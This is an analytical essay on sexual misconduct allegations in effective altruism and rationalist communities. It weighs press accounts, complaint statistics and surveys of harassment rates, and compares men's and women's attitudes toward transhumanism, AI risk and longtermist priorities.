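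Even if the men in these groups behaved no worse than other men, the shortage of women would mean more unwelcome advances for each woman. Suppose every man in a group makes one unwelcome advance a year to a woman in it. With equal numbers of men and women, each woman gets one on average. With 2.6 men per woman, as in the 2024 EA Survey, she gets 2.6, and in a group that is 85 percent male she gets nearly six. Gopalakrishnan's three invitations in a year fit this pattern. She also reports that the men argued with her when she said no, which the ratio can't explain.

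The San Francisco house is the main evidence that complaining is riskier when people's home, social and working lives overlap. A woman who accuses a housemate may lose her home, her friends and her professional contacts at once. In a video after the TIME article, Joseph compared such houses to fraternity houses backed by billions of dollars but without an HR department. Another TIME source, under the pseudonym Lucretia, made a similar point in a long post to women entering Silicon Valley, saying they may be safer in companies with HR departments than in shared houses and at parties. Formal structures may be necessary, but somebody still has to use them. CEA had an HR department, lawyers and an anti-harassment policy when Riley sent his document.

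The job interview is the clearest example of men's control over careers, because Cotton-Barratt has said that the account is about him. The woman depended on her host for a chance at a job, a position in which it is hard to object or leave. Other women asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals. Such fear is enough to keep people quiet, but it isn't evidence that reprisals are common. Only some of the women said they had lost work, and Bloomberg's anonymous source gave the most specific account.

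The CFAR summary is the best evidence that a shared mission can protect a man accused of abuse, because the committee considering the claims recorded that he supported the organisation's goals. Some of Bloomberg's sources also said that peers had dismissed allegations as minor compared with the threat of an AI catastrophe, or had warned that complaints would harm AI safety. But people also protect useful men without any such mission. Astrix (2026), in *Reflecting On a Few Very, Very Strange Years*, begins with the engineer Susan Fowler's 2017 essay about Uber, where managers declined to discipline a man who had harassed her, because he was a "High Performer". The mission may give effective altruists and rationalists a grander excuse than other people, but the women's accounts can't show that it makes them more forgiving.

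The demands for proof appear in nearly all the accounts. Gopalakrishnan said she had learned to override her gut feelings because they weren't rational, and that people could cover up injustice "under the guise of intellectuality". In an earlier essay, *On sexism in the effective altruism community*, Lorenz writes that when she told people a man kept touching her, they suggested that he might be autistic or might have thought he and she were closer than they were. She also recalls a student who tweeted that a man had hit on her at an EA meetup. Strangers asked the student to define flirting, and one ran a poll in her replies to find out what other women in EA thought.

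Many people in these communities would defend asking for evidence, and they could cite Forth's case. Wise wrote in August 2022 that she had to weigh the harm to an accused person if a complaint was wrong against the harm to others if it was right. She wanted to act against bad behaviour and also to "give people a second or third chance". A ban or a dismissal can damage someone's life, so it should rest on evidence. But Lorenz wanted the touching to stop, and someone could have told the man so without first establishing what he had intended, so much of the evidence her listeners wanted was irrelevant to her request.

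### The dispute over polyamory

Several of the women told TIME that EA's polyamorous subculture was a key reason the community had become hostile to women. They thought it encouraged men, often men who controlled careers, to recruit younger women into relationships that made the women uncomfortable. Some members replied that this criticism was prejudice against an unusual but consensual way of living. TIME acknowledged that plenty of people, including many women, share partners enthusiastically. Nobody has good data on how many effective altruists are polyamorous, but a former EA data scientist guessed about 30 percent.

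Commenters discussing the article on the EA Forum made the argument more carefully. One thought the risk factor was having many people without committed relationships, because they proposition one another more, rather than polyamory itself. Another replied that polyamory increases the number of people who may do so, since people with partners can still look for more. They nearly agreed that the risk depends on whether someone is looking for new partners. By that standard, a single man and a married man in an open relationship present the same risk, and four people in a closed polyamorous relationship present none.

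This explains the number of advances better than it explains their character. A man who accepts the first refusal does little harm, whether or not he is polyamorous. In Gopalakrishnan's account, the men kept pressing, and they used polyamory's reputation as the more enlightened arrangement as leverage. A monogamous man could press a junior colleague just as hard with different arguments. Polyamory also plays no part in what Fran says Riley did. No one has compared polyamorous and monogamous members of the same community, which would be necessary to show that polyamory raises the risk of coercion rather than of awkward invitations.

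It was still a mistake to treat Gopalakrishnan's complaint mainly as an attack on a minority, because she had reported how particular men behaved when she turned them down, and her description could be accurate even if polyamory is harmless.

### An EA problem or a Bay Area problem

Wise's question to TIME, how to tell a community problem from a Bay Area problem, has some basis. Soon after publication, the Community Health team went through the article's cases on the EA Forum. One of the accounts of the man at Joseph's dinner resembled a public accusation against someone whom CEA had banned from its events almost five years earlier, and who had since become a critic of EA. The male co-leader of the San Francisco house had attended one of the movement's main conferences about five years before, and the team had decided not to admit him again. Quinn-Elmore had also last come to an EA conference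 about five years before, and the team had never referred anyone to her. The team hadn't known about some of the other cases.

Part of Lucretia's post supports Wise's side. She mostly criticizes Silicon Valley, with its rich investors, group houses and psychedelic drugs, and says she has since found an AI research community in another city where harassment is dramatically less common. If she is right, harassment depends more on the place than on an interest in AI.

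The reply that blames the Bay Area fits other cases badly. Cotton-Barratt was a board member in Britain and one of the most central figures in EA. After he identified himself as the man in the article, one forum user admitted having hoped that the man was a marginal figure and then having come to assume it without evidence. Riley worked at CEA's office in Oxford. These two cases show that effective altruists can't attribute every case to the Bay Area, but they are too few to compare one place with another.

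Another defence is that CEA has limited authority. *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (Future Perfect, 2023), by a Vox writer who belongs to the movement, calls the stories horrifying and notes that such scandals often involve an institution that ignored warnings or covered up. It argues that EA is harder to fix because it is loosely knit and CEA has power over only parts of it. That argument applies to a private house in San Francisco, where CEA could do little except bar the man from its own events, but not to CEA's own employees, over whom it had an employer's full authority.

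### Objections to the coverage

Critics of the Bloomberg article complained that it gave no dates for most of the incidents, though many had happened years before. One person with firsthand experience of both communities in the Bay Area wrote on the EA Forum that readers would wrongly conclude that the abuse was continuing and that the men had kept their standing. The commenter said that Dill was no longer welcome in the group house where the commenter lived, and that organisers had barred another accused man from meetups. The complaint about dates is fair, because a reader deciding whether to join a community needs to know how recent an assault was.

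But another forum user pointed out that the named cases might be misleading. A woman whose community took her side risks less by letting a magazine publish details. If people retaliated against her, she will probably ask the reporter to remove anything that identifies her or the man. The identifiable cases will therefore tend to be those in which the community eventually acted, and critics who check only those will get too favourable an impression. Outsiders cannot check the other cases, which is also a problem for anyone wrongly accused.

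Some of the women were unhappy with the coverage too. Lucretia wrote that her post told her story "without media distortions" and that she didn't want people to read it as hatred of EA, parts of which she loved. She said two things had held back her career in AI alignment: a sexually abusive pickup-artist scene that overlapped with part of AI safety, and an AI community in Silicon Valley that retaliated when she reported harm. She was especially critical of restorative justice, which she argued came from communities with high levels of police violence, where it protected people from unfair imprisonment. Wealthy startup founders, she argued, face no such danger. She also alleged that an accused man can appoint and pay the person who investigates him. She had already spoken to TIME, so her post adds detail and argument but not a new, independent case.

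### Reports from 2026

A few hours after Fran's post appeared, the EA Forum user AbsurdlyMax published a more general complaint, *Effective Altruism (and the adjacent communities) has a Sexism problem* (2026). He had mostly written it before reading hers and had intended it for Draft Amnesty Week, when members share unfinished writing. An archived copy lists a score of 17 for his post, against 683 for Fran's documented case. The few people who commented mostly agreed with him, and one woman wrote that some rationalists use data to make their sexism look like science.

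AbsurdlyMax thinks it doesn't matter whether EA has more harassment than other communities. He argues that effective altruists would never settle for an average charity, so they shouldn't settle for average sexism. This is a persuasive reason to improve, and would be even if EA were already better than most places. But it can't support the claim that the movement's culture is unusually bad, which requires the comparison he sets aside. He adds that when he told people about harms done to him, nobody questioned his story or suggested that the other person was neurodivergent. His experience contrasts sharply with Lorenz's, though the two may have been describing very different incidents.

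In *On sexism in the effective altruism community*, Lorenz wrote that EA wasn't "particularly sexist" but had its own flavour of sexism, and she praised the Community Health team. She blamed a handful of people for most of the harm and a larger number for getting defensive about it. She later said she no longer knew whether she agreed with her earlier judgement.

On 25 October 2026, Lorenz and two other women asked people to report harassment and discrimination, mainly in AI safety (Lorenz 2026, *Discrimination in AI safety*). One of them, Sarah Gokhale, who now works at Coefficient Giving, says that she left CEA because its leaders mishandled Lorenz's case, and that she sees sexual harassment and discrimination in the AI-safety field every week. Lorenz and Gokhale are rare examples of women who have publicly given their reasons for leaving. But both left an employer and stayed in the field,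 so a survey of people who had quit the movement would miss them.

The three women will talk to each person by phone and need to know who she is, but will share nothing without her permission. They accept second-hand accounts only from people who witnessed the incident or have evidence of it, which should screen out many rumours. The accounts won't show how common misconduct is, because the women are asking for incidents rather than surveying everyone in the field. They want to persuade funders to set minimum standards for the organisations they support, and may not need a rate to do so, since a funder can require a working complaints procedure without knowing how many people will need it.

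## Is misconduct more common there than elsewhere?

How common misconduct is matters more to a woman deciding where to work than to a funder setting minimum standards. One EA Forum user wrote that if the movement were unusually predatory, it would be right to warn women against applying for jobs in it. The same warning would put them at more risk if the movement were safer than the alternatives. The public evidence is too weak to say which is true.

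### What a comparison needs

Comparing rates of misconduct requires a definition of misconduct, a count of incidents and a count of the people exposed to them, both for the community and for a similar population. Effective altruism has a count of complaints and a rough estimate of its membership, but no agreed definition and no count of incidents. For the rationalists, there is little data beyond a few questions in a blog's reader survey.

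It also matters whether the rate is per man or per woman. If men in EA committed misconduct against women at the same rate as male students at a university with equal numbers of men and women, the average woman in EA would still experience more of it, because men outnumber women in EA.

### Nineteen cases in a year

Julia Wise told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year in her seven years in the job, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious harassment. *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) describes every case that the Community Health team handled in one twelve-month period, roughly 2021. It gives the total as 19 but lists 20 cases.

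Many of the cases had nothing to do with sex. One person had endangered another member and sent threatening messages, another seemed to be exaggerating their accomplishments, and a funder wanted advice on a grant that might cause embarrassment. The clearly sexual cases include an assault, unwanted touching at a local group, and a programme participant's discomfort about past sexual or romantic contact with a member of staff. At least three cases concerned events from years earlier, so the list isn't a count of what happened in 2021.

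Young (2026), in *EA sexual harassment*, counts three to six of the 19 as clearly sexual misconduct. Estimates of the movement's size run from about 4,700 to 10,000 people, which gives a rate of 0.03 to 0.13 percent a year. He compares this with Harvard, Stanford and MIT, whose offices for sex-discrimination complaints receive disclosures equal to about 0.6 to 2 percent of the campus population each year and formally investigate 0.09 to 0.17 percent. Young is not convinced that EA is unusually bad, and says that if he saw such data about another community, he would guess it was better than most.

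The gap in disclosures looks much smaller after two adjustments. Most people who report sexual misconduct are women, and women were about 29 percent of effective altruists in the 2022 survey, compared with around half of a typical campus. The Community Health team also misses many complaints. It isn't the HR department for EA organisations, as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Frequently Asked Questions* states, and local organisers handle some problems themselves. A commenter suggested multiplying Young's figure by about a hundred to allow for this. Young thought that was far too much but could see a case for five.

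| | Effective altruism | Three universities |
|---|---|---|
| Young's figures, per member | 0.03–0.13% | 0.6–2% |
| Per woman, if all complainants are women | 0.10–0.44% | 1.2–4% |
| Per woman, with five times as many EA complaints | 0.5–2.2% | 1.2–4% |

The ranges in the last row overlap, and adjusting for two other differences would probably narrow the gap further. Many students live on campus, whereas some effective altruists meet only once a month, which leaves less time for misconduct to occur. American universities also require many of their staff to report misconduct that students tell them about, which produces reports that a voluntary service would never receive.

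### More reports, or more misconduct

A high number of reports can mean that people trust the reporting system. Durham University, which Young attended, made sexual assault easier to report and then spent several years at or near the top of the British rankings for reported assaults. At Berkeley, sexual harassment reports rose by 45.3 percent and sexual assault reports by 26.1 percent between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years (Lavapies, 2026, *UC Berkeley sees 45% increase in sexual harassment reports in 2025*). The university says the rise may come from more incidents or from greater awareness and easier reporting. If Berkeley can't interpret a change that large in its own figures, comparing it with a movement that has no membership list is even less reliable.

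Under-reporting distorts a comparison only if it is worse on one side. If women report one incident in five both at a university and in EA, both rates will be too low by the same factor, and their ratio will be right. There are conflicting reasons to think that EA's reporting rate differs. CEA has several people working on complaints and encourages members to report even small concerns, which should increase the number of reports. But the mixture of work and social life in EA makes it harder to recognise what is worth reporting.

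A comment by one woman on Young's post illustrates the second problem. Men had flirted with her inappropriately at more than half of the ten or so EA conferences she had attended, for instance through the conference app or in meetings that were supposed to be about work. She could not recall this happening at any of about 20 other professional conferences. She reported none of it, mainly because she wasn't sure it broke the rules. She said she would have known at once at an ordinary conference. She also thought things had improved in recent years.

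Another woman, who works in Washington, had the opposite experience. She said that drunk older men routinely groped women at work events there, and that EA organisers had been far more helpful than anyone in her industry. Both women had experience of EA and of somewhere else, which makes their comparisons more useful than most, but they were comparing EA with very different places.

### How the question changes the answer

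Surveys can reach people who never complained, but their results depend heavily on what they ask. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results* (2018) mentions surveys in which anywhere from 12 to 85 percent of women had experienced sexual harassment at work. People tend to say yes more often to a list of specific acts than to the word "harassment", and a question about a whole career will catch more than one about the past year. These are some of the figures available for other groups:

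- Among more than 650 scientists who answered a 2013 online survey about fieldwork, 64 percent had experienced gender-based harassment, including remarks about looks or about men's and women's intelligence. 20 percent reported unwanted physical contact, including assault. The figures come from Harvard Magazine's *Harvard professor Katie Hinde links harassment to academia's "leaky pipeline"* (2014).
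- Of 3,845 people who answered a 2015 survey of contributors to Wikipedia and its sister projects, 38 percent were confident that they had been harassed and 15 percent were unsure. That survey, summarised in Wikimedia's *Investigate existing research on in-product communication and/or survey*, covered harassment of every kind.
- A 2024 survey by LeanIn and McKinsey, which Young cites, found that 35 percent of women in American companies had experienced sexual harassment at some point in their careers.

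Almost any community would look safe compared with the 64 percent figure and dangerous compared with the 12 percent figure. None of these figures is for Bay Area technology firms, which would be the fairest comparison for the rationalists and many AI-safety researchers. Young does include a 2017 survey of open-source programmers, but he had to convert answers about their whole lives into a yearly rate.

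The 2018 Slate Star Codex survey is more useful because effective altruists and other people answered the same questions. It asked its 8,077 respondents, "Have you ever been sexually harassed or assaulted at work?" Scott Alexander, who ran the survey, later compared the two groups, looking only at female victims and male perpetrators for simplicity.

| | Effective altruists | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
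| Women ever harassed or assaulted at work | 18% | 20% |
| Women ever harassed or assaulted outside work | 57% | 61% |
| Men who admitted doing it at work | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Men who admitted doing it outside work | 16.2% | 16.5% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Only 99 of the women were effective altruists, so the true difference at work could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points in their favour to 7 points against them. Alexander doubted that anyone could conclude anything from the data.

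In Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Survey Harassment Rates* (2018), a reader called Rachael pointed out that the survey asked which industry people currently worked in, but asked about harassment at any time in their lives. An engineer who was harassed years ago as a waitress would count toward engineering's harassment rate. Similarly, a woman who was harassed at 19 and discovered effective altruism at 25 would count toward EA's. Everyone surveyed also read the same rationalist blog, so the survey can't show how rationalists compare with outsiders.

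In California the result was the opposite, with women in EA more likely than other women to report harassment on several measures. They were also more often bisexual and polyamorous, but the gap remained after adjusting for that. Alexander didn't adjust for age, and the women in EA were younger. Younger women have had fewer years in which to be harassed, so age alone would normally make their lifetime figure lower, unless they also define harassment more broadly. The numbers were very small, but little other survey evidence suggests that the Bay Area might be worse than the rest of the movement.

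### Findings that stayed internal

CEA has collected better information than this. *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans people* (2023) announced that Catherine Low and two colleagues on the Community Health team were studying event feedback, the EA Survey and the complaints they had received. Low wrote that they were open to finding that things were "really bad" or "not all that bad". The team's May 2023 update, *Community Health & Special Projects*, reported that they had analysed much of the existing data and hoped to publish some findings soon. They later carried out about 40 interviews. In December 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities opened a separate survey on harassment and gender-related experiences at the team's request.

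When a forum user asked what had happened to the project, Low replied that the team had written a long internal document and shared recommendations with EA organisations and groups. She said the team had not posted a write-up on the forum because of "bureaucratic reasons". In May 2026 Young looked for published results and found none. The interviews may be hard to anonymise in such a small community, but a table of how many women reported each kind of experience would not identify anyone. Publishing one would help readers more than further argument about Wise's 19 cases.

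Researchers could survey effective altruists about harassment even though the movement has no membership list, as they have done with climbers. The organisers of the climbing survey gave no margin of error, the outdoor retailer REI reports, because the respondents were people who had seen the survey and chosen to answer. A survey of effective altruists could partly address this problem by asking each woman about specific acts in the past year, first at EA events and then at other events she attended. Each woman would then judge both settings by her own standard, as the commenter who had been to 30 conferences did.

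### The house and its probabilities

The residents of the San Francisco house in TIME's investigation also tried to use a base rate after two women accused a man who lived there. One resident wrote in their shared document that, depending on the definition, "something like 1-10% of people" have committed sexual assault, and concluded that the probability of living with someone who had done something horrible was between 27 and 96 percent.

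If each of *n* housemates has a probability *p* of having committed an assault, and their histories are independent, the chance that none of them has is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that at least one has is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The quoted message doesn't give the number of housemates, but 31 is the only whole number that produces both of its percentages:

- with *p* = 1%, 1 − 0.99<sup>31</sup> ≈ 27%
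- with *p* = 10%, 1 − 0.90<sup>31</sup> ≈ 96%

The arithmetic is correct, but it would give the same answer for a house of that size in which nobody had accused anyone. The residents needed to know how likely it was that this man had done what the women said. Bayes' rule, the standard way to work that out, starts with how likely the act was before the accusation and adjusts for how much more likely the accusation would be if it were true than if it were false.

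Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 5 percent of men in his position have done what his former girlfriend described. Suppose also that she would accuse him with a probability of 30 percent if he had done it, since many women never tell anyone, and 1 percent if he had not. Then the probability that he did it is:

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 61%

The second woman's account would raise the probability further, to about 98 percent if it were independent of the first and just as strong. But the man said that she was using the accusations to keep control of the house. A resident who took that seriously might think she was only three times as likely to give her account if it were true as if it were false, which would put the probability at 83 percent.

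The result depends most on how often innocent men face such accusations. If the figure were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the first accusation alone would give a probability of only 24 percent. The residents could have looked for evidence on this point, for example by asking whether the former girlfriend had told a friend at the time or kept any messages. They also needed less certainty than a criminal court, because they were deciding whether a man should go on living with them.

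### Who counts as a member

The residents' base rate is more useful for thinking about the whole movement. If 1 to 10 percent of people have committed sexual assault at some time in their lives, an ordinary community of 5,000 would contain 50 to 500 of them. A reporter who investigated any community of that size for long enough would probably find seven women with serious accounts, so the number of women in TIME's article doesn't show that EA is unusual. By the same reasoning, three to six sexual cases a year is so few that most incidents may never reach the Community Health team.

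Critics and defenders can also each improve their case by changing who counts as a member. Only about a third of the people in the San Francisco house were effective altruists, so a critic who includes what happened there should also include the other two-thirds among the people exposed. If a defender excludes a man because he last attended a conference five years ago, the defender should also exclude everyone else who has drifted away, which would bring the total below 10,000.

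Under-reporting is the bigger problem for Young's calculation. Using the larger estimate of membership instead of the smaller one halves the rate, while including unreported cases could multiply it by five or more. His figures therefore can't show that women are safer in EA than at Harvard. But the critics have no rate, and many of the accounts they rely on come from people on the edge of the movement or outside it. Wise thinks EA is "not that different" from other communities. Frances Lorenz, whose complaint against CEA is the best documented, has also guessed that the rate is about the same as in comparable communities.

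They may well be right about the average, but there could still be a serious local problem. Much of the abuse that women described to TIME took place in the Bay Area, and Alexander's small Californian sample also suggests a problem there. If any part of these communities is worse than its surroundings, it is most likely the Bay Area, but testing that would require asking the same questions in a survey of women at the region's technology firms.

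## Do men and women want different futures?

Even if women were as safe in these communities as anywhere else, a mostly male group might work towards a future that most women wouldn't choose. That would require men and women to want different things, at least when they have similar training. Surveys find differences, but interests and profession usually matter more than gender.

### Star Wars fans, furries and students

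Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be too proud of this technological terror you've constructed*, asked 6,840 people about transhumanist ideas. Most were fans recruited online or at conventions: 4,770 anime fans, 1,507 furries (fans of animal characters with human traits) and 236 Star Wars fans. The other 327 were students at a university in east Texas. Everyone rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and each person's score was the average of the five ratings. The statements concerned cloning to extend life, gene therapy against ageing, uploading one's mind to a supercomputer before death, nanotechnology to enhance human abilities, and using technology to evolve humankind.

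| Sample | Men | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star Wars fans | 5.00 | 4.48 | 0.52 |
| Furries | 4.52 | 4.47 | 0.05 |
| Anime fans | 4.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| Students | 3.32 | 2.78 | 0.54 |

Men endorsed transhumanism more, but gender accounted for only about 0.4 percent of the variation left unexplained by the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.004). The sample people belonged to accounted for about 4 percent. Star Wars fans who weren't men were keener on transhumanism than male anime fans were, and much keener than male students.

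A gap of half a point is easier to notice than you might expect from the figure of 0.4 percent. It is about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen male anime fan would outscore a randomly chosen fan who wasn't a man about 59 percent of the time.

The gaps among Star Wars fans and students were just as large as the gap among anime fans, and only the furries showed no comparable gap. Brooks and colleagues describe all the samples except the anime fans as showing no difference, since the other gaps were not statistically significant. But the Star Wars and student samples were much smaller, and the researchers used a strict correction because they were comparing many pairs of groups. Without it, both gaps would count as significant.

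Nearly a third of "everyone else" were non-binary or chose another label, so the group does not represent women alone. About a tenth were transgender women. People who have thought about changing their own bodies may be more open to technologies that change bodies. If so, the gap between men and women alone could be wider than the table suggests.

The results partly fit the strong version of the feminist argument, that transhumanist ideas are themselves masculine and so should appeal more to men. Brooks and colleagues suggest that transhumanism attracts men because it affirms Western ideals of masculinity such as rationality and self-sufficiency. But they didn't measure how much their respondents valued those ideals, and they leave the question to future research. The respondents were also mostly fans of fiction, who may like the idea of uploading their minds without wanting anyone to spend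 money on it.

### The risks and benefits of AI

Women are also warier of AI. Beatrice Magistro, who studies AI governance at Northeastern University, and four colleagues surveyed 3,049 Canadians and Americans in November 2023. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, people rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, both below the midpoint of 5, so the average woman was close to neutral and the average man leaned slightly towards the benefits.

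Magistro and her colleagues attribute the gap to women's greater aversion and exposure to risk. To measure aversion, they asked people to choose between a certain $1,000 and a 50 percent chance of $2,000, which are worth the same on average. More women than men chose the certain $1,000. Men and women who preferred the gamble thought AI was about equally risky, and the gap appeared only among people who chose the certain money.

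Women hold many of the clerical and administrative jobs that AI could replace. Among people without a university degree, women were more likely than men to lose out if AI changes the job market. People with more education saw less risk in AI, but women still saw more risk than men with the same education.

In an experiment, the researchers also had participants read about an employer that was considering generative AI, and varied the chance that it would create more jobs than it destroyed. When the chance was 30 percent, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98. When a net gain in jobs was certain, the gap disappeared. Magistro told Euronews (2026) that the difference "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty".

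This experiment is the best guide to interpreting the other AI surveys. Men and women liked the same outcome about equally but differed in the odds they would accept to get it. A survey in which women are gloomier about AI may therefore be weak evidence of which future they want. But the result might not extend to transhumanism. Nearly everyone favours more jobs, whereas many people would refuse to have their minds uploaded even if the procedure were certain to work.

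Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, object to treating women's caution about AI as a shortcoming. They argue that AI's harms are real, that hesitating can be a reasonable response, and that researchers shouldn't take men's lower level of concern as the standard. They analysed British government surveys of 9,172 people from 2023 and 2024, in which 20.9 percent of men and 15.5 percent of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. The gap was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health or the environment.

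Calling women "risk-averse" can make men's attitude look like the natural one, which is an example of androcentric thinking. One could equally call men reckless and ask why they are. But the surveys can't show whose level of concern is correct, because the same gap would appear whether women worried too much or men worried too little.

Unfamiliarity can't be the main reason American women are less optimistic about AI than men. In Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 50 percent of men and 47 percent of women said they used chatbots. Two years earlier, women had been 11 points behind. But only 11 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 22 percent of men, almost the same as before. Men are still more likely to use chatbots daily, at 27 percent compared with 20 percent of women.

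British women are similarly doubtful. In King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, 18 percent of women agreed that AI is positive for humanity and 44 percent disagreed, while men were more evenly divided. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) reports that students are more positive than the public, but there is still a gap between male and female students.

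### Men and women who work on AI

The imagination claim is about people who build or study AI, so a comparison among experts is more relevant than one among the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts drawn from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

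| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Public: AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 22% | 12% |
| Experts: AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 63% | 36% |
| Experts: more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% |
| Experts: AI will benefit them personally | 81% | 64% |

The gap between men and women on the first question was 10 points among the public and 27 among experts. This is the strongest survey evidence for the critics, because it means expertise in AI doesn't bring men's and women's views together. But men were nearly twice as likely as women to be positive in both groups, so the two gaps are similar as ratios. Profession also made a bigger difference than gender. Women who worked on AI were three times as likely as other women to expect good results, and more likely than men in the general public.

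Part of the gap between male and female experts may come from what they work on. The conferences covered social science, policy, identity and ethics as well as technical research. If women more often study the harms of AI and men more often build it, men and women within the same specialty could differ much less than the table suggests. The expert results also represent only the people who answered, and they can't be adjusted to match the whole profession because there are no reliable figures on its make-up.

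Many experts share the critics' worry about whose views count. Three-quarters of the experts McClain and colleagues surveyed thought that AI's designers did at least a fair job of considering men's views, but only 44 percent thought the same of women's views. This doesn't prove that designers neglect women, but the respondents know many designers.

### What effective altruists want to work on

Among effective altruists who took the 2022 EA Survey, men gave existential risks higher priority relative to global poverty and mental health than other respondents did. About 3,000 respondents rated causes from 1 (effective altruists should give the cause no resources) to 5 (it should be the top priority). The organisers subtracted each person's average rating for global poverty and mental health from their average for AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks. The result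 was higher for men even after the organisers adjusted for age, engagement, ethnicity and several other characteristics.

Men and women also differed on the ideas behind these causes. Men agreed more that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds. They were less inclined to think that ants can feel pain, and they gave animal welfare a lower priority. Feminist critics would expect a pattern like this, but the survey can't show why it exists.

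In 2024 the organisers asked respondents to divide the movement's resources by percentage among four groups of causes. Being a man was only marginally associated with giving more to longtermist causes. Engagement with the movement mattered far more:

| Average share of resources | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term causes that help people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

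The two surveys measured different things, so they don't show that men and women have grown closer since 2022. Suppose a man and a woman both give a 4 to global poverty and to each of the four existential risks, but she gives mental health a 4 and he gives it a 2. Her score on the 2022 measure is 4 − 4 = 0, and his is 4 − 3 = 1. He looks more longtermist even though they value the longtermist causes equally. On the 2024 question, both might give those causes 35 percent.

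The 2024 question also put animals in a separate group and used the word "longtermist", which the 2022 ratings did not use for AI and the other named risks. The organisers warn against treating one measure as a replacement for the other. Fewer people also answered in 2024, so a difference of the same size would have been harder to detect. In the ratings of single causes, however, women and non-binary people gave climate change and mental health a higher priority than men did.

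The effect of engagement has at least two possible explanations. People may become more longtermist as they spend time in the movement, or people who favour near-term causes may be less likely to become deeply involved. If women favour near-term causes more often than men do, the second explanation would mean that some women leave or stay on the margins because of their priorities, and the views of those who remain would look more like the men's.

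### A dozen women in alignment research

AE Studio's 2024 survey provides the only direct comparison of men and women in alignment research. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, women were slightly less likely than men to think of alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were more likely to want researchers from many disciplines, and slightly less likely to think alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering.

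The first result is what one would predict from Evelyn Fox Keller's idea that men learn to seek knowledge through control. But about 125 researchers took part, with nearly nine men for every woman, so only about a dozen were women. If answers on the five-point scale vary by about one point from person to person, the margin of error for an average of twelve women is nearly 0.6 points either way. Changing one woman's answer from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" would have moved the women's average by 0.17. A slight difference between the men and women may therefore be due to chance.

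AE Studio's survey was also exploratory. It asked about personality, moral values and research strategy without settling on a few hypotheses beforehand, and comparing men and women on that many questions will turn up some differences by chance. Nearly all the respondents were recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. One reader who had quit the questionnaire partway through suspected that it had mainly reached junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the sample had funding for their work and about 75 percent had been doing it for more than a year. That answers the doubt about the sample as a whole, but the sample still had too few women.

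A much larger group, the 719 MATS applicants who stated a gender, gives the result some support. Women were disproportionately interested in AI governance and in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. MATS noted that the interest in cooperative AI seems to match women's preference for coexistence in AE Studio's survey. But applicants' fields of study could explain both interests just as well. Applicants' interests also reflect the work they want and might get, which may differ from what they think the field needs most.

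### What an even split would change

Simple arithmetic shows how much a group's average opinion depends on its gender composition. Let *m* be men's share of the group, *M* the men's average and *W* everyone else's. The group's average is then *mM* + (1 − *m*)*W*. If men's share changes and nobody changes their mind:

change in the group's average = change in men's share × (*M* − *W*)

In the 2024 EA Survey, 68.8 percent of respondents were men. Among the Canadians and Americans in Magistro's survey, men's and women's average views of AI's risks differed by 0.49 points on the scale from 0 to 10. If the gap were the same among effective altruists, going from 68.8 to 50 percent men would change the movement's average view by about 0.09 points (0.188 × 0.49). Replacing every man in an all-male group with a woman would change the average by only 0.49 points.

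The gender gap is larger among AI experts, so the effect is too. Among them, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to be good for the United States. The overall figure was 56 percent, which implies that about three-quarters of those who answered were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would be 49.5 percent. About half the experts would then be optimists, rather than a clear majority, though they would still be far more optimistic than the public.

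A larger effect would have to come from something other than averaging, such as setting the agenda, since one person can raise a subject that nobody else had thought of. If a group of twenty planning to end ageing has never discussed menopause, one woman who brings it up may change what the group works on, even if she agrees with the others about everything else. The weak version of the feminist argument, which is about what a group overlooks, depends on this kind of contribution, so it could be true even if men and women gave the same answers to every survey.

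The gender of leaders could matter because influence is so unequal. One woman who controls a large grant budget may have more effect than a few hundred new women at the bottom of a movement. There is little reason to expect her to hold typically female views, if there are any. Replacing a man with a woman changes the expected opinion only by the average gap between men and women, which most surveys find to be small compared with the differences among women. But whoever controls the budget also chooses staff and grantees, so any difference in her judgment could affect many other people's work.

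Who stays may be just as important. Suppose half the women who join a group disagree with its priorities and soon leave, while men who disagree stay. A survey would then find men and women in close agreement, and the formula would predict that recruiting more women would change almost nothing. If the group kept the women who disagreed, its average could move much further than the formula predicts, because the women's average would change as well as their numbers.

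### Why the groups most worried about AI are mostly male

Small average differences can strongly affect who joins a group of enthusiasts. Among the anime fans, men's average enthusiasm for transhumanism was a third of a standard deviation higher than women's. In a population with equal numbers of men and women and the same gap, if scores follow a bell curve, men will outnumber women by about two to one among people who score at least two standard deviations above the women's average. A modest difference in taste could therefore partly explain a mostly male transhumanist movement.

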